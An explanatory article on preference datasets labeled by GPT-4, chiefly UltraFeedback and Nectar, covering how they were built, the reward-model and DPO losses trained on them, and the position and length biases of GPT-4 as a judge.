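# UltraFeedback, Nectar and other preference corpora labeled by GPT-4

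## What preference corpora are and why GPT-4 was asked to label them

A preference corpus is a dataset of prompts, each with several responses and a judgment of which response is better. Late in a chatbot's training, when the language model can already follow instructions, developers use the corpus to train it to give answers that people like. People made the judgments in the large public corpora of early 2023. That autumn, two university groups released corpora judged by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. UltraFeedback, from a group around Tsinghua University, has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses scored by GPT-4. Nectar, from the University of California, Berkeley, has seven responses per prompt, ranked by GPT-4. Open chat models such as Zephyr and Starling were soon trained on these corpora. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still lists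 UltraFeedback among the best-known preference datasets.

### From judgments to a chat model

The general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the chat model against that reward model.

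A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives a single number, r, for the quality of a response. Nobody can write down the correct number for a given answer, so developers fit the model to comparisons. They use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater picks response A over response B:

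P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each training pair has a better response, called chosen, and a worse one, called rejected. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means making this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

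If the model gives both responses the same score, the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen response two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores it two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the most influence on training. The formula has no term for how much better the chosen response was, so a slightly better response counts as much as a far better one. A pair with its labels swapped trains the model to prefer the worse response.

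There are two common ways to use the finished reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the chat model itself unchanged, at the price of n times the writing. The alternative is to train the chat model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximize is

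average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a reward model is only reliable on responses like those it has seen. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tried both uses with about 10,000 human comparisons and a LLaMA model of seven billion parameters. Human raters preferred the starting model to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 44% of instructions. Best-of-1024 sampling raised that to 51% and PPO to 55%. Pushing harder did not keep helping: past some point the reward went on rising while the win rate fell, a pattern known as over-optimization.

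PPO is awkward to run, since it keeps several large models in memory and has to generate text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the penalized objective above has an exact solution. The ideal policy gives each response its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solve that equation for r, and the reward becomes β times the log of the ratio between new and old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

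loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_chosen) / π_ref(y_chosen)) − β log(π(y_rejected) / π_ref(y_rejected)) )

π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y for the prompt in question, and π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. In words: DPO makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to where the model began, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

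A group with a few graphics cards and a file of response pairs could now train a chat model on preferences. But the model learns only from the responses in the file. In the derivation, the starting model writes these responses itself (on-policy data), while in a public corpus they come from other models. To reduce this mismatch, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses.

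### The open data of 2023

By mid-2023 the algorithms were public, and the main constraint was data. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) counted the data that an open-source group could download. Lengths are in tokens, the word pieces that language models process.

| Corpus | Pairs | Average response (tokens) | What people compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 118,263 | 95 | Replies in open-ended chats with an assistant |
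| OpenAI Summarization | 92,858 | 37 | Summaries, mostly of Reddit posts |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 19,578 | 188 | Answers to questions, written with the help of web search |
| OASST1 | 17,966 | 221 | Replies in conversations from the volunteer project OpenAssistant |

The Anthropic set comes closest to what a chatbot developer needs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers asked Anthropic's models for help or advice and picked the more helpful response. The researchers kept only comparisons in which the worker chose a preference stronger than the weakest option. Replies in the Anthropic set average less than a third of the length of those in UltraFeedback. The summarization set is large but covers only one task, and the two sets with longer answers have fewer than 20,000 pairs each. Cui and colleagues concluded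 that the existing sets were too small or too narrow to improve a general chat model, and attributed this to the money and time that human annotation takes.

Human labels were also noisy, though they were considered the gold standard. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that reward models reach at most 60 to 70% accuracy on the test portions of sets like these, because the annotators disagree.

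### Why GPT-4

The first reason to use GPT-4 was price. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $300 per 1,000 comparisons, while a pool of simulated raters built on GPT-4 and other OpenAI models cost $12. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated the cost of labeling a pair of summaries. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Each label took two runs, the second with the summaries in reverse order, and each run used 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, for a total of about $0.06. Google's human annotation service would have charged about $0.67. At those rates, labeling a set the size of Anthropic Helpful costs roughly $79,000 with people and $7,000 with GPT-4, before counting the cost of recruiting and training annotators. Long chat answers cost more to label with either method.

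GPT-4's labels were cheap, and they agreed with human judgments about as often as humans agreed with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made GPT-4 credible as a rater. The study collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 questions. When both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed 81% of the time. Dubois and colleagues also found roughly equal agreement, though at lower rates. Their simulated raters matched the majority of three crowdworkers in 65% of cases, compared with 66% for another crowdworker.

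The 85% figure leaves out ties, which are often the hard cases. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. When GPT-4 graded each answer separately rather than in pairs, its agreement with humans was 60%. Agreement was close to 100% when one model was far better than the other, and about 70% when the two were close. Zheng and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 was shown two very similar answers in both orders, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time and usually erred toward whichever came first. On ten math questions, each run in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Adding a reference solution to the prompt cut that to three. GPT-4's own answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when humans were, but Zheng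 and colleagues had too little data to call this self-preference.

Newer judges still have these problems. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's judgments with human votes from a public chatbot-comparison site. GPT-4.1 labeled only 4.25% of queries as ties. Where both GPT-4.1 and the human picked a winner, their choices matched on 2,298 queries and differed on 1,102. This is about 68% agreement, close to what Zheng and colleagues found for evenly matched models.

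The purpose of preference labels is to train a better model, and early results with AI labels were encouraging. Lee and colleagues trained one set of policies on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2. Human judges had no significant preference between the two for summarization or helpful dialogue. For harmless dialogue, the AI-labeled policy did better, with 88% harmless responses against 76%. Yet reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% against 79% for summaries, and 68% against 76% for helpful dialogue). Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness. Dubois and colleagues got a less favorable result with GPT-4. Human judges preferred the outputs of a model trained with PPO on GPT-4's labels in 50% of comparisons, against 44% for the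 starting model and 55% for a model trained on human labels.

A rater that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other might still train a worse model. One possible reason is that GPT-4 and people make different kinds of errors. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 was far more consistent than the crowdworkers, with a variance of 0.1 against their 0.35. Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic data as low in noise and high in bias. Noise tends to average out over many thousands of pairs, but a bias toward long answers does not, so the policy learns it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, treats the AI label as a proxy for the human choice and identifies how the proxy's bias affects later training as a key question.

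Using GPT-4 labels was still a good choice for a group without a data budget, and later work supports this. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic data at equal budgets. They priced a human-labeled example at $1.30 and a synthetic one, including the text itself, at one to two cents. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data. On helpfulness, $13,000 of human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of three base models, but on summarization it never did. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the synthetic examples also had different prompts and responses, and a language model judged the results.

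### The yardsticks

Results on these corpora come mostly as scores on five benchmarks.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, written by Zheng and colleagues, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Each question has a follow-up, and a model's score is the average grade out of 10 that GPT-4 gives its 160 answers. AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm and its 805 instructions. It reports the percentage of instructions on which GPT-4 prefers a model's response to that of a reference model, originally text-davinci-003. A second version uses GPT-4 Turbo as the reference, so its win rates are much lower and can't be compared with those from the first.

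GPT-4 is the judge in both. When a model trained on GPT-4's preferences scores higher, the gain can mean better answers, answers closer to those GPT-4 prefers, or some of each.

TruthfulQA does not depend on a rater's taste in the same way. It has 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). The best model tested in the paper was truthful on 58% of them, and humans on 94%. TruthfulQA was one of the tests behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by Hugging Face that averaged scores on fixed-answer benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. A model trained on TruthfulQA's questions would therefore score higher on both the benchmark and the leaderboard.

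RewardBench tests reward models directly. Lambert and colleagues built it partly because UltraFeedback and Nectar came without test sets. Each item has a prompt, a response that a human has verified as better, and a worse one, for instance code with a bug. The reward model passes if it rates the better response higher, so guessing scores 50%. The benchmark's main sections are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, and a section of older human preference sets counts at half weight. Scores soon clustered near the top. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced the benchmark with *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts, most with one right response among four. This change lowered the guessing rate to 25% and the average score by about 20 points. They also found that a high-scoring reward model can do badly in PPO if it and the policy come from different base models.

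### What each kind of evidence can show

Papers, dataset cards and the prompts sent to GPT-4 show how the builders intended to make a corpus, but even a sound plan can be undermined by errors in the code. Because the files are public, anyone can check them for faults such as wrong scores or contamination (benchmark questions in the training data). Inspecting the files can prove that a fault exists and show how common it is, but not how much it harms a model.

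Researchers check the labels by comparing GPT-4's choices with those of people or other models. Two people often disagree, so a mismatch with one person is weak evidence of an error. A consistent pattern, such as a preference for longer responses, is a more useful finding.

Benchmark scores of released models are the most plentiful evidence about a preference corpus and the easiest to overread. If Zephyr scores well, UltraFeedback was good enough to train a strong chat model, but the score doesn't separate the corpus's effect from those of the base model, the earlier fine-tuning and the algorithm. Researchers can isolate that effect only with a controlled comparison that changes nothing but the preference data. The result applies to the base model, training method and benchmark they chose, and if the benchmark is MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, it also reflects GPT-4's judgments.

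## How UltraFeedback was built

Cui and colleagues designed UltraFeedback around four requirements for a chat model. It should follow instructions, including any restrictions on format or method. It should be helpful, which they define as giving useful and correct answers. It should be truthful, without invented facts or self-contradiction. It should also be honest, meaning that it expresses doubt where its knowledge is limited. A wrong answer with a clear warning attached can rate low on truthfulness but high on honesty, because honesty concerns the stated confidence rather than the facts. The four requirements guided the choice of prompts and later became the four aspects that GPT-4 rated.

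### Prompts from six datasets

The team looked for prompts that challenge a particular ability, so that models of different strength would give answers of different quality. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets.

| Source | What it contains | Sampling rule |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | All questions |
| FalseQA | Questions with a false premise | The whole training set |
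| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that a language model has rewritten to make them harder | 10,000 at random |
| UltraChat | Conversations generated by ChatGPT | 10,000 at random |
| ShareGPT | Conversations with ChatGPT that users shared online | 20,000 at random |
| FLAN | Language-processing tasks, such as translation, phrased as instructions | 3,000 at random from the step-by-step reasoning subset, and ten per task from three other subsets |

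FLAN, a Google collection, needed a more elaborate sampling rule because it covers so many tasks. In a plain random sample, the tasks with the most examples would crowd out the rest, so Cui and colleagues took ten prompts per task, giving small and large tasks equal weight. They borrowed this scheme from Orca, a Microsoft project that trained a small model on GPT-4's explanations, and left out FLAN prompts that were too long.

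Evol-Instruct, UltraChat and ShareGPT supply 40,000 prompts, or 63% of the total. TruthfulQA adds just over 1%, though the presence of its questions in a training corpus later became a problem. Most of the remaining 23,000 or so prompts come from FLAN, and the rest come from FalseQA. Roughly a third of UltraFeedback therefore consists of language-processing exercises rather than typical chatbot requests.

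Some of these exercises were too hard for the models of 2023. One prompt in the data that Cui and colleagues released asks for a Tamil translation of a sentence in Oriya, another Indian language. Falcon-40B and WizardLM-13B both produced near-gibberish, and GPT-4 gave both the lowest rating. Two equally bad responses don't show which to prefer, so a prompt like this can add little to a preference corpus unless a stronger model also answers it.

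### Seventeen models

On their project page, Cui and colleagues call diversity the core requirement for the corpus. They sent each prompt to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, so each model answered about 15,000 prompts. The table shows GPT-4's mean rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, of each model's responses in the released data. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

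| Group | Models and mean ratings |
|---|---|
| Commercial | GPT-4 (4.50), GPT-3.5 Turbo (4.48), Google's Bard (4.12) |
| WizardLM | 70B (4.15), 13B (3.91), 7B (3.45) |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70B (3.92), 13B (3.80), 7B (3.41) |
| UltraLM | 65B (3.70), 13B (3.64) |
| Other models built on Meta's LLaMA | Vicuna-33B (3.95), Alpaca-7B (2.98) |
| Models with other origins | MPT-30B-Chat (3.92), StarChat (3.15), Falcon-40B-Instruct (2.60), Pythia-12B (2.60) |

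Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model in the pool to separate writing style from quality. Models from one family tend to write alike. Llama 2 Chat, for example, often opens with a greeting and says that it is happy to help. If the only model with this habit were a strong one, a reward model could get most of its training pairs right by recognizing the greeting, without learning anything about what makes an answer good. With three sizes in the pool, the greeting appears in both weak and strong answers, so it is a poor clue to quality and the reward model has to rely on the rest of the text. Within each family, GPT-4 rated the larger models higher. Size predicts much less across families, and Falcon at 40 billion parameters did no better than Pythia at 12 billion.

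This separation is only partial. OpenAI's two models have average ratings of about 4.5, a third of a point above the next best, and the pool contains no weak model from the same family. Text that reads like ChatGPT's therefore still tends to get a high rating. GPT-4 also rated its own responses. It leads GPT-3.5 Turbo by only 0.015 points, so the averages don't suggest that it strongly favored its own answers over GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but they can't rule out a preference for a style that both models share.

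Because the four models are drawn at random, neither OpenAI model is among them for 57% of prompts. The best response then comes from Bard or an open model, and it may not be very good. "Chosen" in UltraFeedback means better than other responses to the same prompt, so the quality of chosen responses varies a good deal from prompt to prompt.

Later builders kept the general recipe but questioned the random choice of responses. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, name Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, as later products of this kind of pipeline. They object that it treats every prompt alike, so the judge's work is largely wasted when the four random responses are about equally good. Their own version uses a pool of 30 freely downloadable models and trains a reward model as the data comes in. The reward model predicts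 how good each response is and how uncertain that prediction is. Only two responses per prompt then go to the judge, and the best-performing selection rules pick two that probably differ a lot in quality. The method matched or beat fixed sampling rules with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. It saves only on judging, since all 30 models still have to answer each prompt before the system can pick two responses. That is worthwhile when the judge is expensive, as GPT-4 was in 2023.

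### Principles

The models did not simply receive the user's prompt. With each one came a system prompt, a text that a model reads before the user's message, and it contained a principle for the model to follow. Cui and colleagues wrote one principle by hand for each theme and had GPT-4 write ten more in the same vein. The hand-written ones cover four themes:

- Honesty: admit uncertainty, with words such as "probably" and "I guess", and say "I don't know" if necessary.
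- Verbalized calibration: end the response with a percentage that states how confident the model is.
- Truthfulness: stay faithful to known facts and to the given context.
- Helpfulness: give accurate, relevant and up-to-date information in a positive and engaging way.

Cui and colleagues report "over forty" principles, which is consistent with eleven for each of four themes, or 44 in total. They decided which themes suited each source dataset, then drew a principle at random for each response.

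The principles were also meant to add variety. A model hedges more under an honesty principle than under a helpfulness principle, so the corpus contains more kinds of response than 17 models would produce by default. But two responses to the same prompt therefore usually differ in both the model and the principle. If GPT-4 prefers a confident answer from Vicuna to a hedged one from MPT, the pair alone isn't enough to tell whether Vicuna had more knowledge or MPT hedged because of its principle. The principles can also add odd text to the responses. For example, if a model complied with the calibration principle, its response ends with a confidence percentage that the user didn't ask for.

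### Two annotations from GPT-4

GPT-4 judged every response twice, under quite different conditions.

For the aspect ratings, it saw the prompt and all four responses at once. Cui and colleagues wrote a separate document for each aspect, with a short definition and a description of what deserves each score from 1 to 5. The scale for instruction-following runs as follows:

1. Irrelevant: the response has nothing to do with the instruction.
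2. Partial focus: it deals with one part of the instruction, and poorly.
3. Partial compliance: it meets the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other, or it attends to both with slight deviations.
4. Almost there: it comes close, with minor deviations.
5. Comprehensive compliance: it meets every requirement.

GPT-4 wrote a rationale of at least one sentence for each rating. Each of the four aspects has its own template, so each prompt required four requests. The whole corpus required about 256,000 requests, which produced just over a million ratings.

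Cui and colleagues put the four responses into one request so that GPT-4 would rate them all by the same standard. Its strictness might vary between separate requests. Earlier evidence from Zheng and colleagues supports this choice. In their study, GPT-4's judgments matched people's less often when it graded answers one at a time than when it compared them. However, rating responses together means that each rating may depend on the other responses in the request. A mediocre response probably gets a higher rating beside three bad ones, and the order of the responses may also influence GPT-4.

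For the critique, GPT-4 saw one response on its own. The template asks it to act as a teacher giving a student specific and constructive feedback, considering all four aspects together. The feedback must not reveal a reference answer or add requirements that the instruction did not contain. GPT-4 wrote an average of 143 tokens of feedback, then gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The template defines only 1 (the worst) and 10 (the best), whereas the rating documents describe every score on their scales. The critiques took about 256,000 more requests.

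The ratings and the overall score also differ in whether GPT-4 gives its reasons first. Language models produce text from left to right, and each word can depend only on what precedes it. In the example that Cui and colleagues publish, the rating comes before the rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced the rating and is closer to a justification after the fact. The overall score comes at the end of the critique, after GPT-4 has set out the response's weaknesses. In principle, that should make the score better considered, although GPT-4 gives it without seeing the other responses.

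UltraFeedback's overall score and the average of its four aspect ratings are both reasonable measures of quality, but they can rank the same responses differently, so anyone who trains on the dataset has to choose which to trust. The choice mattered more than it should have because some of the overall scores in the released files were wrong.

### The vitamin D example

One of the ShareGPT prompts is "what's the general consensus best time to take vitamin D supplements". Cui and colleagues print the four responses to it in full, with GPT-4's ratings for instruction-following.

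| Model | Response length (words) | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 46 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 4 |
| UltraLM-13B | 187 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 285 | 5 |

Falcon's response recommends taking vitamin D in the morning or afternoon and suggests asking a healthcare professional about the dose. GPT-4's response says many experts recommend taking it with a meal that contains healthy fats, and that mornings may be better than nights because of possible effects on sleep. Llama 2's response is a numbered list that recommends taking it in the morning, after sun exposure, with a meal, and at the same time every day. UltraLM's response recommends the morning or early afternoon, then moves on to people who get little sun, to large weekly doses, and to interactions with other medicines.

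GPT-4 as judge marked down its own response and Falcon's for the same reason, a lack of detail about the factors that affect timing. Cui and colleagues present this as accurate criticism. It is fair for Falcon's response, which never mentions food. The 4 for GPT-4's response is harder to defend, because the user asked for the general consensus on one question and the response gives it in 100 words. Nothing in the written scale for instruction-following rewards detail that the user did not request. UltraLM's top-rated response argues for taking supplements in the morning because the body makes more vitamin D from sunlight then, which doesn't follow. That flaw belongs under truthfulness or helpfulness, so it needn't have lowered UltraLM's score here, but it shows that a response can get a 5 for instruction-following despite faulty reasoning.

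The ratings never fall as the responses get longer. With four responses this could easily be chance, and the longer answers do include more information. UltraLM-13B also scored higher than GPT-4 on this prompt, reversing their order over the whole corpus, where GPT-4's responses average 4.50 and UltraLM-13B's average 3.64.

### From ratings to pairs

Reward models and DPO need pairs of responses, and four responses can form six pairs. For the vitamin D prompt, the instruction-following ratings alone would show which response is better in five of them. Llama 2 and UltraLM have the same rating, so it can't determine which of their responses to label "chosen".

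With six pairs for each of its 63,967 prompts, UltraFeedback would have 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues trained their reward model, UltraRM, on 340,025 of them. The other 43,777 pairs, or 11.4%, were ties. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) also reported 340,025 pairs for UltraFeedback in *RLHF Workflow*, where they compiled statistics on ten open preference datasets. For datasets with several responses per prompt, they counted every possible comparison except those between responses with the same score.

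The main versions of UltraRM used the average of the four aspect ratings, which produces fewer ties than a single aspect would. A single rating from 1 to 5 has only five possible values, while the average moves in steps of a quarter point and has 17. But some of the differences it records are small enough to be unreliable. Two responses with averages of 4.25 and 4.5 differ by one point on one aspect, and a different run of GPT-4 might well have reversed their order. In the standard Bradley-Terry loss, such a pair counts as much as one with averages of 2 and 5. For UltraRM, Cui and colleagues added a margin to the loss, a term that pushes the rewards further apart when the ratings are further apart.

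UltraFeedback's 340,025 comparison pairs make it nearly three times the size of Anthropic Helpful, the largest human-labeled set that Cui and colleagues compared, but the pair count makes UltraFeedback look larger than it is. Each Anthropic pair records a separate decision by a person, while UltraFeedback derives all six pairs for a prompt from the average ratings of four responses. If A beats B and B beats C, the pair of A and C adds no new judgment. The corpus is still large, with more than 255,000 responses averaging 305 tokens.

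The pattern from the vitamin D example also appears across all untied pairs. Dong and colleagues report that preferred responses average 279.5 tokens and rejected ones 211.1, a difference of about a third. This is equally consistent with a judge that favors length and with a pool in which the stronger models write more, so that the longer response is often the better one. Human labels can show the same gap. In HelpSteer, a corpus rated by people, preferred responses are 30% longer, but in Anthropic's human-labeled comparisons the difference is only 12%. Averages like these can't separate a bias from a real difference in quality, which would require comparing responses of similar quality but different lengths.

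### Limits that the builders stated

Cui and colleagues say the whole project rests on the assumption that GPT-4 can stand in for human annotators and judge fairly. They accept that GPT-4 can't reproduce human preferences precisely in every situation, and they leave the search for better ways to collect preference data to future work.

Cui and colleagues also list gaps in coverage. All conversations in UltraFeedback are single-turn, with one user message and one response, because of limited time and budget. This matters for a chat model because people ask follow-up questions, and MT-Bench includes them. It also leads to some strange ratings. One user asked, "could you answer questions as if you are Shrek". Vicuna-33B cheerfully agreed and invited the user to begin, and GPT-4 rated the response 5. Bard's entire response was "Ogre.", which got a 1. Vicuna's reply is clearly better, but it only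 promises an impersonation. The user would have cared whether Vicuna could keep it up for ten questions, and the corpus can't record that. For UltraRM, Cui and colleagues partly made up for this by mixing in the Anthropic Helpful data, which contains longer conversations.

Math and programming are another weak area. The UltraFeedback paper's chat model, trained with UltraRM, did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on these tasks. The paper suggests that a lack of relevant data in UltraFeedback and the limits of the base model are possible causes.

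Cui and colleagues did not deliberately add any prompts about safety, and they warn that models trained on the corpus may still produce toxic or unethical text. However, the ShareGPT prompts come from real users, some of whom probably asked for things that a chatbot should refuse. A refusal doesn't carry out the instruction, so it risks a low rating for instruction-following, and none of the four aspects gives credit for avoiding harm. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) explains that when a corpus reduces the ratings to one chosen and one rejected response, the label has to favor either helpfulness or safety if the two conflict. UltraFeedback's rating documents give GPT-4 no rule for choosing between them.

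## How Nectar and similar corpora were built

UltraFeedback used GPT-4 to grade each response, while Nectar used it to rank the responses. Banghua Zhu, Evan Frick and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released Nectar in November 2023, together with a reward model and a chat model trained on it, both named Starling.

Nectar has about 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, and GPT-4 ranked each set of responses from best to worst. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so the full dataset yields about 3.8 million comparisons, the figure given in The Decoder's news article on the release, *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. That is eleven times as many pairs as in UltraFeedback, though they all derive from 183,000 rankings. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), which used Nectar to test reward models,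 lists Nectar's size as 365,000 without explaining the count. Two pairs per prompt would give roughly that number.

Nectar's builders published less about their method than UltraFeedback's did. *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, the release page by Zhu, Frick and colleagues for the chat model of that name, left the details to a forthcoming paper. Researchers who later used or imitated the corpus describe some of the steps.

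### Prompts and responses

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* lists six sources for Nectar's prompts. One is UltraFeedback itself, and three others, ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct and FLAN, had already supplied prompts for UltraFeedback. The remaining two are LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots, and Anthropic's human-labeled comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper gives no breakdown by source, so the size of the overlap with UltraFeedback is unclear. Because of this overlap, similar results on the two corpora are not fully independent evidence.

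Unlike UltraFeedback, Nectar also includes conversations with several turns and, from the Anthropic data, requests that a chatbot should refuse. Both corpora are mostly useful for English.

The same paper names five models that wrote the responses: Mistral 7B Instruct, the smallest Llama 2 Chat model, GPT-4, and two variants of GPT-3.5 (Turbo and Turbo Instruct). Each prompt has seven responses, so some models may have answered more than once, or the team may have reused responses from the source datasets, several of which include them. The Starling model cards, which describe the released models, don't resolve this.

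Nectar's pool of five models is much narrower than UltraFeedback's pool of 17. Three of the five come from OpenAI, and the two open models have only seven billion parameters each. A reward model trained on Nectar is therefore probably at greater risk of learning to recognize OpenAI's style instead of quality than one trained on UltraFeedback, whose pool includes several strong open models.

The criteria GPT-4 used to rank Nectar's responses are known mainly from Mitsu, a smaller multilingual corpus that Devine (2024) built in *Are You Sure?* with instructions modeled on Nectar's. Mitsu's criteria are relevance, truthfulness, accuracy, detail, either creativity or factual correctness (depending on the task), and fluency in the user's language. Devine added the fluency criterion, and the others are probably much the same as Nectar's. GPT-4 had to weigh all the criteria in a single ranking,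 whereas UltraFeedback has a separate rating for each aspect.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favors a response because of its place in the list. The Decoder reports that the Berkeley team found GPT-4 tended to rank the first and second responses it saw highest. Zheng and colleagues had already noticed a preference for the first of two similar answers. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues showed that, with ChatGPT as the judge, they could make the much weaker Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions just by changing the order of the responses.

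If a corpus always listed the models' responses in the same order, the models listed first would win too often, and a reward model would learn to treat traits of their responses as signs of quality. With two responses, a builder can get a verdict for each order and discard the pair if the verdicts conflict. Seven responses have 5,040 possible orders, which is too many to try.

According to Devine, Nectar's builders used randomized pairwise comparisons. He adapted the idea for Mitsu and published his full instructions to GPT-4, which present seven responses in random order, labeled A to G. The instructions also give a second random order, in which GPT-4 must comment on each response in under 40 words before ranking them all. Because GPT-4's context includes these comments when it writes the ranking, the second order should weaken the link between a response's place in the prompt and its final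 rank.

No documentation shows how well the procedure worked for Nectar. The Starling model cards include neither the instructions given to GPT-4 nor any measurement of the remaining bias. Shuffling stops the bias from favoring any particular model, but each ranking can still depend on the order in which GPT-4 saw the responses.

Devine's results suggest that this dependence is strong. He had GPT-4 rank each of Mitsu's 2,714 sets of responses five times, changing only the two random orders. He set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. Only 8.4% of top responses and 20.2% of bottom responses kept their place in all five rankings. Mitsu covers 62 languages, and its responses come from models that were strong for early 2024, so Nectar's English rankings may be steadier. But GPT-4 ranked each Nectar prompt only once, so finding out which rankings are stable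 would require running the judge again.

Devine then trained a chat model on the half of Mitsu with the most consistent rankings. It averaged 7.91 on MT-Bench across six languages, against 7.71 for a model trained on the whole corpus, though the two tied at 7.98 in English. It also beat a model trained on a random half in every language. GPT-4 Turbo assigned the scores, and Devine calls the differences relatively small, but he suggests that filtering Nectar the same way could improve it.

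### Rankings and ratings

A ranking gives the order of the responses but not how far apart they are in quality. In UltraFeedback's vitamin D example, the ratings for instruction-following were 5, 5, 4 and 3. A strict ranking would have to put one of the top two responses ahead of the other, even if neither was better. Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1 could produce the same ranking, although the last response would be far worse than the rest.

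Nectar's total of 3.8 million comparisons is the number that 21 pairs per prompt would give if there were no ties. UltraFeedback lost some of its possible pairs to ties. A ranking can also allow ties. In Mitsu, for example, GPT-4 could put an equals sign between two responses.

When GPT-4 rates responses, it may be stricter on one prompt than on another, and a five-point scale can give the same score to two responses that a direct comparison would separate. Unless a developer adds a margin to the loss, as Cui and colleagues did for UltraRM, the extra information in ratings helps mainly by removing ties.

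### The likelihood of a ranking

A reward model can learn from a whole ranking at once. The usual formula is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from two responses to any number K. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

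P(1 over 2 over … over K) = ∏ₖ exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + exp(r_k+1) + … + exp(r_K))

where the product runs over k from 1 to K. The last factor is always 1, because only one response is left. For three responses this becomes

P(A over B over C) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)) × exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))

Suppose the reward model gives A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. A comes first with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665, and B then comes second with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731. The ranking A, B, C has probability 0.486, and the loss, its negative logarithm, is 0.72. If GPT-4 had ranked the responses in the reverse order, the probability would be 0.024 and the loss 3.72. If all three scores were equal, each of the six possible orders would have probability 1/6 and the loss would be 1.79.

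The alternative is to split the ranking into pairs and apply Bradley-Terry to each, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. With the same scores, the three pairs have probabilities 0.731 (A over B), 0.881 (A over C) and 0.731 (B over C), which multiply to 0.471. This product treats the three comparisons as independent, so it is not the probability of the ranking. About 13% of the total probability goes to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can produce.

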